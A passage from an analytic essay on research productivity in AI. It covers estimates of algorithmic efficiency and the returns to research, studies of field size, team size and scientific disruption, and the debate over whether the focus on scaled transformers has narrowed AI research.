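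*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed challenge. It separates two steps that the 2020 paper combines, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. It uses patents as its measure of ideas and follows American firms over four decades. Patents per unit of research input have risen, and the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth after accounting for patents has declined. If these findings are right, something other than a shortage of inventions is holding growth back.

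Patents are an imperfect measure, because firms can file more of them for smaller inventions. The paper's first version, from 2025, found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting either, which partly answers this objection. The disagreement matters in practice because, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, adding many AI researchers is the obvious remedy if each researcher now achieves less, but not if the constraint is elsewhere.

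*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) also finds that the returns to research rose in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. It infers that research results now go out of date sooner and that competition over technology has increased sharply. A company's research can therefore become more effective without giving it a lasting lead. AI companies face a similar problem when a rival adopts their technique within eight or nine months.

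These studies make me less confident that ideas are getting harder to find across the whole economy. They matter less for AI, where researchers can directly estimate how much new methods improve efficiency instead of relying on patents or economic growth.

### Jones's equation and the return to research

Charles Jones published a more flexible model of research in 1995. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it is

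dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ is the elasticity of that speed with respect to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. λ is below 1 if additional researchers partly repeat each other's work.

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year. Efficiency might then go from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so the yearly gain falls from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33. Ideas are getting harder to find, as the 2020 paper uses the phrase, whenever β is above 0.

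Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = R^λ ÷ A^β

This rate is steady only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranging gives the return to research:

λ/β = g_A/g_R

Doubling research effort eventually quadruples efficiency if the return is 2, and doubles it if the return is 1. Growth rates here are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate equal to the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

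Ideas can get harder to find even when the return to research is high. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and the number of researchers by about 7 per cent, which implies a return, the ratio of the two rates, of about 5. Each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. The industry could afford that increase for decades, even though research productivity fell throughout.

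### How quickly have AI methods improved?

To estimate the return for AI, researchers first need to know how fast efficiency grows. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. It used each model's size, amount of training text, publication date and how well the model predicted standard passages from Wikipedia and an older collection of text.

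They then fitted a formula in which each year of progress works like a fixed percentage increase in both model size and training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so the gains multiply. For example, if better methods doubled both the effective model size and the effective amount of text every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

Their central estimate is also that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over the same period, growth in compute contributed more to better performance than better methods did.

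The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so the result can't show whether progress was slowing down or speeding up. Alternative formulas in which newer methods gain more from larger scale fitted the data about equally well, so the data don't establish how much of the measured progress comes from innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

Later estimates differ. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer estimate in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. The two estimates use different measures of performance, so the faster one isn't proof that progress has accelerated.

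All of these figures measure savings in reaching a level of performance that some model has already reached. An insight that let models keep learning after deployment might barely affect these figures. They are therefore a better guide to the supply of incremental techniques than to the supply of paradigm-level insights.

### What return do these figures imply?

Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, combine efficiency growth of 1.1 a year with data on OpenAI's inputs. They put the growth rate of its compute at 1.3 and that of its staff at 0.85, which correspond to increases of about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year. They weight compute at 0.67, their estimate of its share of research spending. Research effort then grew at

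0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

a year, or about 3.2-fold. The return to research is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96.

On these figures, research effort and efficiency both roughly triple each year, which is evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. If they were not (β = 0), and λ were 1, tripling research effort each year would also triple the growth rate of efficiency each year. A threefold rise in efficiency in the first year would then be followed by a 27-fold rise in the second and a nearly 20,000-fold rise in the third.

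No published estimate is close to that. Even if the doubling time did fall from eight months to 4.5, the growth rate rose only 1.8-fold over several years in which research effort grew many times over. The only other explanation within the model is that additional effort has almost no effect, which would be an even stronger reason to doubt that more resources speed up discovery.

The estimated return depends heavily on which measure of efficiency you choose. The table keeps OpenAI's inputs fixed and changes only the efficiency estimate. The periods don't match exactly, so the last column is only a rough guide.

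| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time | Yearly gain | Implied return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 14 months | 1.8-fold | 0.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-2 level | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 |
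| Estimate used by Chan and colleagues | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 1.6 |

Most of these estimates leave out post-training improvements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that these improvements add a further threefold gain each year. If that is right, total efficiency rises about ninefold a year, and the implied return is 1.9.

The measure of effort matters as much. Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns using the number of published papers instead of OpenAI's staff and compute. Their statistical method came from a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho on estimating how research effort turns into ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why that work focused on software, which is probably the closest comparison to AI research.

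Chan and colleagues use paper counts to estimate returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1 and from 0.4 to 2.7, so returns below 1 are quite possible there.

I put little weight on the difference between these results and the 0.96 from OpenAI's inputs. OpenAI also benefits from outside research, much of it in universities, where Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise the estimated return. But too broad a count gives absurd results. For example, measuring effort by the total number of AI papers, which has grown by only about 9 per cent a year, would imply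 a return of about 13.

The separate exponents are even less certain. Chan and colleagues average them across the three subfields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of improvement, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one alone.

Compute and methods also improved together, so some of the measured efficiency gain may have needed larger training runs. If so, the return would be lower when compute grew slowly. Ho worked on the 2024 efficiency estimate, the survey of methods and the 2025 article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

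The evidence that β is above 0 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of the return. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software and AI, including the 2024 survey, suggest β is above 0. If it is, efficiency would grow more and more slowly with a fixed research workforce and no help from AI systems.

Whether the return is above or below 1 matters most if AI systems take over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the AI systems' contribution could then outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. When people do the research, a return slightly above 1 differs little in practice from one slightly below it.

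### Why falling benchmark gains prove little

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) appears to offer simpler evidence of diminishing returns. It reports that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school to professional level, rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025. Meanwhile, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025.

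Test scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so yearly gains can shrink even when a model's underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose ability rises by the same amount every year, and the score follows the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for such tests. The score might go from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95 and 98, with yearly gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points.

A small gain in points near the top of a benchmark can remove almost as large a share of the remaining errors as a much bigger gain lower down. Going from 60 to 76 per cent removes 40 per cent of the errors, and going from 90 to 93.6 per cent removes 36 per cent. Some MMLU questions also have wrong answers in the official key, so the practical maximum is below 100 per cent.

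El Louadi may be right that progress takes more and more effort, since the efficiency estimates suggest the same. But the MMLU scores would look much the same whether or not ideas were getting harder to find. A fair test would need a measure that can still improve a lot, such as the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance.

### What happens if research effort grows more slowly?

With a return of 1, efficiency eventually grows as fast as research effort. If effort triples every year, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If effort grows only 1.5-fold a year, the same gain takes about 5.7 years once growth has settled at the new rate. A different return changes both times by the same factor.

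| Return to research | Years for a tenfold gain if effort triples yearly | Years if effort grows 1.5-fold yearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The slowdown is gradual because the laboratories still have the large workforce and stock of chips they built up earlier. If λ and β are both 1, the first tenfold gain after the change takes about 3.6 years and the second about 5.3. If both are 0.5, the return is still 1 but the adjustment is slower, and the first tenfold gain takes only about 2.9 years. An outside observer could easily miss the change for a few years.

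If effort stopped growing altogether, progress would slow far more, even with no cuts to researchers or chips. With λ and β both equal to 1, the first tenfold gain would take about eight years and the next about 82.

Research effort can't triple every year for long. The computing power a dollar buys has recently grown by about half each year, so tripling experimental compute each year requires doubling the spending on it. Ten years of doubling would take OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute from about $9 billion to about $9 trillion, close to a third of current US GDP.

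It is much harder to say when growth will slow. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power or capital, or the growth of the wider economy, may eventually limit compute. Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Such forecasts can easily be too early, as Donoho's 2023 forecast of a limit on training costs probably was.

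*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the opposite forecast for research in general. It estimates that the world's total research effort is growing by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI systems' cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. Once AI and human cognitive work are similar in size, total effort would grow much faster than it does now. In AI research, this would offset slower growth in staff and spending only if AI systems could do the work that now limits progress and had enough chips left over to test their ideas.

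## Do larger research fields produce more new ideas?

Larger research fields seem to produce more new ideas in total, but far fewer per paper. When a field grows, researchers repeat more of each other's work, some steps still have to wait for earlier ones, and readers concentrate on already famous papers. Finding a paradigm-level insight in AI probably depends on how many different approaches people try, which a count of researchers doesn't measure.

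### Duplicated work and steps that have to wait

Suppose a field has 100 promising directions and each of N researchers picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. On average, the number of directions that at least one person explores is

100 × (1 − 0.99^N)

The table compares this with a field in which 80 per cent of researchers choose among the ten most popular directions.

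| Researchers | Directions explored if everyone chooses at random | Directions explored if 80% choose among ten popular ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 63 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 |

Going from 10 to 100 researchers raises coverage of the field less than sevenfold when they are spread evenly, and less than fourfold when most crowd into popular areas. Even with crowding, 1,000 researchers cover most of the field, because 200 of them work outside the popular areas. A neglected direction needs a certain number of researchers, and a larger field can supply them even if the share working on that direction falls.

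Machine-learning researchers rarely publish failures, so they often can't avoid duplicating each other's work. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that many teams therefore use money and computing power on methods that others have already tried without success.

Extra researchers also help little when each step depends on the last. A project that needs ten one-month experiments, each designed from the result of the one before, takes ten months however many teams join. To avoid waiting for results, teams could run every experiment that might be needed, but with two possible outcomes per experiment, that would mean 1,023 experiments instead of ten.

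The transformer combined a form of attention from 2014, shortcut connections between layers from 2015 and a 2016 method of rescaling numbers. More researchers in 2013 might have found these components sooner, but nobody could have tested the combination until someone had invented all three.

### Attention in large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied how attention shifts as fields grow, using 90.6 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, and 1.8 billion citations. They measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year. They argue that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to well-known papers, which pushes authors to stay close to those papers. They also argue that when many new ideas arrive at once, the ideas compete for attention, so none gradually gains a following.

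The citation patterns fit this account. Chu and Evans compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order doesn't change. The correlation was 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations in years with about 10,000 papers and 16.7 per cent in years with 100,000.

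A few new papers still became famous in large subjects, and they did so quickly. Among papers that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent, the median time to get there was nine years in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in subjects with 100,000. A field can therefore adopt some AI techniques quickly while overlooking many others.

Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, which measures whether later authors treat a paper as a new starting point:

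D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. With values of 6, 2 and 2, D is 0.4. A positive D suggests that the paper disrupted earlier work, and a negative D suggests that it developed that work. Chu and Evans estimated the shares below, and the last row shows those shares multiplied by the number of papers.

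| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share with D above 0 | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share that is highly disruptive (D of at least 0.0256) | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Implied number of highly disruptive papers | 88 | 360 | 600 |

A hundred times as many papers come with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. The number of highly disruptive papers keeps growing, but the last tenfold increase in papers comes with only two-thirds more of them. If the number of papers is a fair measure of research effort, λ in Jones's equation is well below 1.

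The effect of size alone is probably smaller than the raw difference, in which the correlation between yearly top-50 lists is about 0.25 higher for each tenfold increase in papers. In their supplement, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year. The correlation then rose by only 0.09 for each tenfold increase, about as much as it rose with 15 years of ageing. They could not rule out that maturing fields settle on a productive set of central papers and grow as a result.

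The findings may also apply less to ideas that are easy to check. A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can validate, such as deep learning. Small laboratories can also validate most incremental AI techniques, but a fundamentally new idea that performs poorly at first would be easier to overlook.

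### Are small teams more original?

A large field can still contain many small, independent groups. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Of single-author papers, 8.6 per cent were among the most disruptive 5 per cent of all papers, compared with 1.4 per cent of papers by ten-person teams. The ten-person teams were, however, more likely to write highly cited papers. As team size rose from one to 50, average disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

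Small teams still produced more original work when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so a preference for small teams among more original people can't fully explain the pattern. But computer science and engineering were consistent exceptions among the academic subjects. The database covered journal articles, while computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the study provides little evidence about AI papers. Three people wrote the AlexNet paper and eight wrote the transformer paper, but two examples are too few to show how team size affects originality in AI.

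Lin (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defends the finding that larger teams produce less disruptive work, and shows that the measurement period can reverse it. If researchers count only five years of citations, larger teams can appear more disruptive, because small teams' work may take a decade or more to have its full effect. By that standard, it is too early to judge most AI papers written since 2017.

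Team size may also be a proxy for how people work together. *Small teams disrupt?* (2026) describes a preprint by Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou, based on more than 14 million papers, which attributes disruption to the structure of a collaboration rather than the number of people in it. The preprint has not passed peer review. If it is right, a large laboratory could keep some of the advantages of small teams by organising its staff differently.

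### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over several decades. According to *Pandora's Box* (2023), a short summary in a psychiatry journal, they analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and found the same pattern in four other databases.

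Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the result in a preprint, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite those references, so the paper scores the maximum of 1 if it is cited at all. Such papers were relatively more common in older records. The 2023 paper left them out of its plots of the scores but kept them in the analysis.

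A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose papers with complete records always have an average disruption score of 0.02. If 10 per cent of old records lack references, the overall average is about 0.12. If only 1 per cent of newer records lack them, the average is about 0.03. Measured disruption would fall by three-quarters with no change in the papers themselves.

Park and colleagues first replied in a preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), which added a separate adjustment for entries without references. Those entries scored 0.69 higher than other papers. With the adjustment, scores still fell between the start of the series and 1969, but only by about 0.013.

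*Nature* published the criticism and a new reply on 12 August 2026. Holst's university, VUB, claims that correcting the data removes almost all of the decline, although the published paper's title says only that data errors "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, where Park works, reports that his team found a large decline even with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model. Park's team also found that a fifth of the works in that dataset were items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which are not research and naturally have no references.

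Missing references clearly inflated the older scores, but it is still unclear how much decline remains after correcting for them. In late October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved, but that a possible compromise was emerging.

The index itself is also disputed. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that longer reference lists bias the index, because they make a later paper more likely to share a reference with an earlier one, which lowers the earlier paper's score. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index as a measure of innovation in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

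These problems also affect the disruption scores in the studies of field size and team size, but not the finding that lists of top papers change less in large fields. Even a real decline in the average score would not show that there are fewer breakthroughs. INSEAD describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature.

### Does AI use up its own ideas?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues make the most direct case that crowding harms AI. They studied 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, and argue that each breakthrough attracts so much attention that the field loses the variety needed to build the next one.

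The study measured attention by extracting the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculating how unequally papers were spread over keywords. It expressed this as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades, then began rising in 2017 and reached 0.33 in 2025. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 to over 55 per cent.

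The transformer is an obvious possible cause of the change, although it appeared only in mid-2017, too late to have influenced most of that year's papers. The plotted lines are three-year averages, which blur the exact date of the change. Other possible causes are free software for neural networks and the posting of papers before review, both of which had recently become common. In the last few years, AI writing tools may also have made abstracts more alike. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* cites a study of 41 million natural science papers that linked the use of AI tools to a nearly 5 per cent narrower range of topics.

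The share of papers on other topics can also fall without the amount of work on them falling. Stanford HAI's figures, which use a narrower definition of AI, imply that computer scientists published roughly 370,000 papers outside AI in 2013 and about the same number in 2024. The next breakthrough could still come from that work, unless the most capable researchers have left those topics.

Lu and colleagues also tracked 3.7 million authors, labelling each one AI, systems or theory every year according to the field of most of their papers. Their labels changed 918,862 times, and 54 per cent of those changes were to AI. If as many people had left AI as joined it, the figure could not have exceeded 50 per cent, so AI had a modest net gain of at least 70,000 moves over 36 years. Some of the changes probably come from people who work in two areas and switch label whenever the balance of their papers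 shifts. The 54 per cent covers the whole period since 1990, so it isn't evidence that migration increased after 2017.

The paper's own numbers hardly support its description of the typical migrant as mid-career. The probability of moving into AI peaks at an academic age of 31.8 (years since first publication). Someone who first published at 25 would then be about 57.

### Nouns as ideas

The claim of exhaustion is based on counting nouns. Lu and colleagues treat a noun as an active idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as inactive after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas rose after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, but fell back both times. The number of active ideas approached a ceiling after each breakthrough, then fell. The drop was slight after AlexNet and more severe after the transformer.

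New nouns are a weak sign of new ideas. A product's name can appear in thousands of abstracts, and an important insight may be described with an old word, as "attention" was. Lu and colleagues got similar results with noun phrases and with different software, which makes an error in extracting words less likely but doesn't make new nouns a better measure of new ideas.

The end of the series is especially uncertain. An idea counts for 2024 only if it appears often enough in 2025, and the data come from a snapshot taken in December 2025, before databases would have indexed all of that year's papers. The missing papers could make new ideas look rarer than they are and make older ideas look dead when they are still in use. Lu and colleagues call the period since 2022 "too thin for a definitive claim".

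The fitted curves add little support. Each has six adjustable parameters, including two for the decline at the end, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 contains at most six yearly observations, so the curve would fit almost any series that short well.

Lu and colleagues looked for the same cycle in structural biology and found that new ideas rose and fell twice, first around an advance in electron microscopy and then around AlphaFold. In this field, however, the second wave was weaker, and AlphaFold mainly revived old ideas. New ideas began rising again in 2024, which they explain only tentatively.

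The study also doesn't show that less variety delays breakthroughs. On its list, the breakthroughs came at five-year intervals, with AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and widely used language models in 2022. In its data, AI also produced new ideas at a higher rate than the rest of computer science, and the gap widened with each breakthrough.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that concentration can also be efficient. If one method is better, researchers should move to it, and some ideas should be abandoned. Concentration would be harmful if researchers abandoned an approach that the next breakthrough needs, but nobody can yet identify that approach from publication data. Although the study is good evidence that computer scientists' attention has narrowed, it is weak evidence that they are running out of ideas.

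### Strain on peer review

A growing field also needs more people who can recognise a good idea. Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 reviews of conference submissions and found that reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of five between 2017 and 2025. They suggest that many reviewers are newcomers and that organisers struggle to match papers with experts.

The size of the fall is doubtful because the mix of conferences changed. Only the International Conference on Learning Representations has reviews from the whole period, and most of the others have them only from 2023 or 2024. The pressure on reviewers is more plausible. Persuasion cites a study of over two million preprints in which the use of language models was associated with posting 36 to 60 per cent more manuscripts.

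Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with five prolific scientists who each submit about 20 papers a round and 95 others who each submit about two. If topics didn't matter, the prolific five would do 5 per cent of the reviewing without the rule and about a third under its strongest version. Accepted papers then cluster around the five scientists' tastes. The simulation assumes that reviewers penalise a mismatch with their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as a comparable loss of quality, so the result shows how the rule could narrow a field but not by how much.

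### The case for more people

If an idea is rare enough, numbers may matter more than anything else. Suppose each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it in a given year. The chance that at least one of N independent researchers does so is

1 − 0.9999^N

If each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular idea in a given year, a field of 1,000 researchers has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, and the average wait is about ten and a half years. With 10,000 researchers, the chance is 63 per cent and the average wait is about 19 months. But if nine-tenths of the larger field work on an approach that can't lead to the idea, only 1,000 people could find it, and the average wait is again about ten and a half years.

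Lu and colleagues accept that very small communities have their own problems. When rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing. In formal models, such losses result from having too few people to learn from. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans, a co-author of the studies on field size, team size and exhaustion, recommends many small and largely disconnected projects. A large field can organise its researchers this way more easily than a small one.

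Simultaneous discovery is the best historical evidence that a large field will make the discoveries that are possible at the time. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In AI, Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-labelling networks that separate teams developed in parallel. Two other teams described the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data from a compressed description, within a month of each other in the winter of 2013–14. In each case, the idea would probably have appeared at about the same time even if one of the teams had not worked on it.

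When researchers often make the same discovery independently, adding more researchers produces few extra ideas. If discoveries happen at random and each idea has an average of two independent discoverers, about 69 per cent of the ideas that anyone finds have more than one discoverer. Doubling the number of researchers then yields only about 14 per cent more ideas. If the average is 0.1, only 5 per cent of the ideas found have more than one discoverer, and doubling the number of researchers nearly doubles the number of ideas found.

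No one seems to have systematically counted simultaneous discoveries in AI, so it is unclear which example is more typical. The answer probably differs by type of idea. GoogLeNet and VGG were deeper versions of a design that had already won a major contest, so many teams had reason to try something similar. Extra researchers would add most in areas where few people work and nobody else is about to find the same thing, provided that some of them choose to work there.

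## Has the focus on scaled transformers starved other approaches?

Other approaches probably make up a smaller share of AI research than they did before the boom in language models, but some now have far more money. The best-documented case is the search for a replacement for attention. Since 2024, developers have adopted the leading alternatives, but only for some layers of models that are otherwise ordinary transformers. There is much less evidence about ideas that would change the whole system, whose neglect worries critics most.

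### Did AI research become narrower?

The earliest systematic evidence comes from *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), which first circulated in 2020. They selected the AI papers from the 1.84 million papers on arXiv up to August 2020 and used a statistical model to infer each one's topics from its abstract.

They measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, is how evenly the papers spread over topics. The second, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the differences between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two:

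diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum covers every pair. Two equally popular topics at a distance of 1 give a diversity of 0.25. If one of them has 90 per cent of the papers, diversity falls to 0.09. If they are equally popular but closely related, with a distance of 0.2, diversity is 0.05.

Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's diversity measure levelled off earlier. The pattern was broadly similar with a different topic model and with equal samples from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end. "Stagnation" therefore describes the main measures better than "narrowing". The data stop two years before ChatGPT, but Lu and colleagues found that keywords in computer science grew more concentrated from 2017 to 2025, which suggests the trend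 continued.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing infrastructure, and did relatively little work on symbolic methods, health or ethics.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them in 18 versions of the analysis, and companies' research was clearly narrower in only five. The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, so the divide may be partly between elite institutions and the rest.

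This evidence is mostly about relative diversity, and a topic can lose share in a growing field without losing papers. Klinger and colleagues accept that their measures may understate the range of ideas a growing field explores. They also accept that some of the variety may have had little value, for example if academics used older methods because they lacked the skills or computers for newer ones.

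### The charge against the language-model boom

In June 2024 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, estimated that OpenAI had delayed artificial general intelligence by "probably like 5-10 years" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2024). He blamed the end of open publishing at the leading laboratories and the excitement over language models, which he said had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by attracting all the new resources.

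Chollet gave no calculation for the five to ten years. One would depend on what researchers would otherwise have discovered and whether investors would have funded it. Much of the new money came because language models worked, so it would not necessarily have gone to other kinds of AI. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if they could often adapt on the fly to tasks unlike anything in their training data.

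Llion Jones, who co-wrote the transformer paper, said at a conference in October 2025 that record levels of interest, money and talent had "somehow caused the narrowing of the research that we're doing", VentureBeat reports. In his view, investors want returns, and researchers rush out safe papers because they assume that three or four other groups are working on the same idea. He doubts that people hired for a million dollars a year feel free to try wild ideas. He also thinks more people would be looking for something better if transformers worked less well.

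Jones contrasts this with the origins of the transformer, which he says came out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches, without pressure from managers. But those conversations took place at Google, which paid the researchers and owned the chips. His story is better evidence that researchers need freedom than that money hinders them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in a September 2025 interview. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He thinks this makes them a poor starting point for systems that keep learning from experience.

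Chollet and Jones have a commercial interest in the argument, since each has co-founded a company that explores other approaches. Jones is also less hostile to transformers than his speech suggests. He told MUFG, a Japanese bank that has invested in his company, Sakana AI, that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and still saw enormous value in research on them. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI bets that someone will find a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, as quoted in Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

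### How a better design can stay unproven

A new design has to compete with a transformer that thousands of engineers have tuned since 2017, on chips and software that suit it. Suppose the new design needs half as many operations, but its immature software uses the chips only a quarter as efficiently. Each training run then costs twice as much as the transformer's, which makes the new design look worse even though it needs less computation.

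Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, called this problem the "hardware lottery" in 2020. Neural networks had benefited from it, because graphics chips designed for video games happened to suit them. Klinger and colleagues also cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher does best by improving the dominant technology, even though everyone would gain if some people kept working on an alternative.

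A new design's advantage may also appear only in large models. Suppose its avoidable loss, the part of its error that better training could remove, is 20 per cent higher than the transformer's in a run of 10¹⁸ operations. Its loss then falls faster as compute grows, and δ is the difference between the two scaling exponents. The new design catches up after compute has grown by a factor of

1.2^(1/δ)

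If δ is 0.026, the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured between the modern transformer and the LSTM, this factor is about 1,100. A run of that size would cost about $2,000 at recent chip rental prices. If δ is half as large, the factor is about 1.2 million and the run would cost about $2 million. Kyutai used about 40 times as much compute to develop its new speech design as for the final run. At that ratio, a project with a $2 million final run would cost about $80 million.

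On these assumptions, a university group could demonstrate a design with a large advantage, but a design with a moderate advantage would need a company's backing. The claim that the focus on scaled transformers has starved other approaches is therefore most plausible for ideas that are moderately better or that start out much worse, and less plausible for ideas that are far better from the beginning. The larger version of the original transformer took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

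### The defence, and two readings of the "Bitter Lesson"

Improvements to a common design are easy to share, so gains can build on each other for years. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in their first five years, Cornell computer scientist Sasha Rush concluded that nothing important in the core design had changed and that the innovations had come in data, training and various extensions. In Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview recorded for a Stanford course, he added that a fixed design can make it more interesting to study how training scales or how to spread it over many chips.

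Defenders of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton's essay of March 2019. He argued that general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. In chess, for example, programs that used massive search beat those that relied on human understanding of the game. A transformer that learns to predict text contains few hand-written rules about language and improves with more compute, so it seems to fit the lesson well.

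Sutton now suggests that his own lesson may eventually count against language models. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, so in a sense human knowledge is built in. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because experience is not limited by how much people have written.

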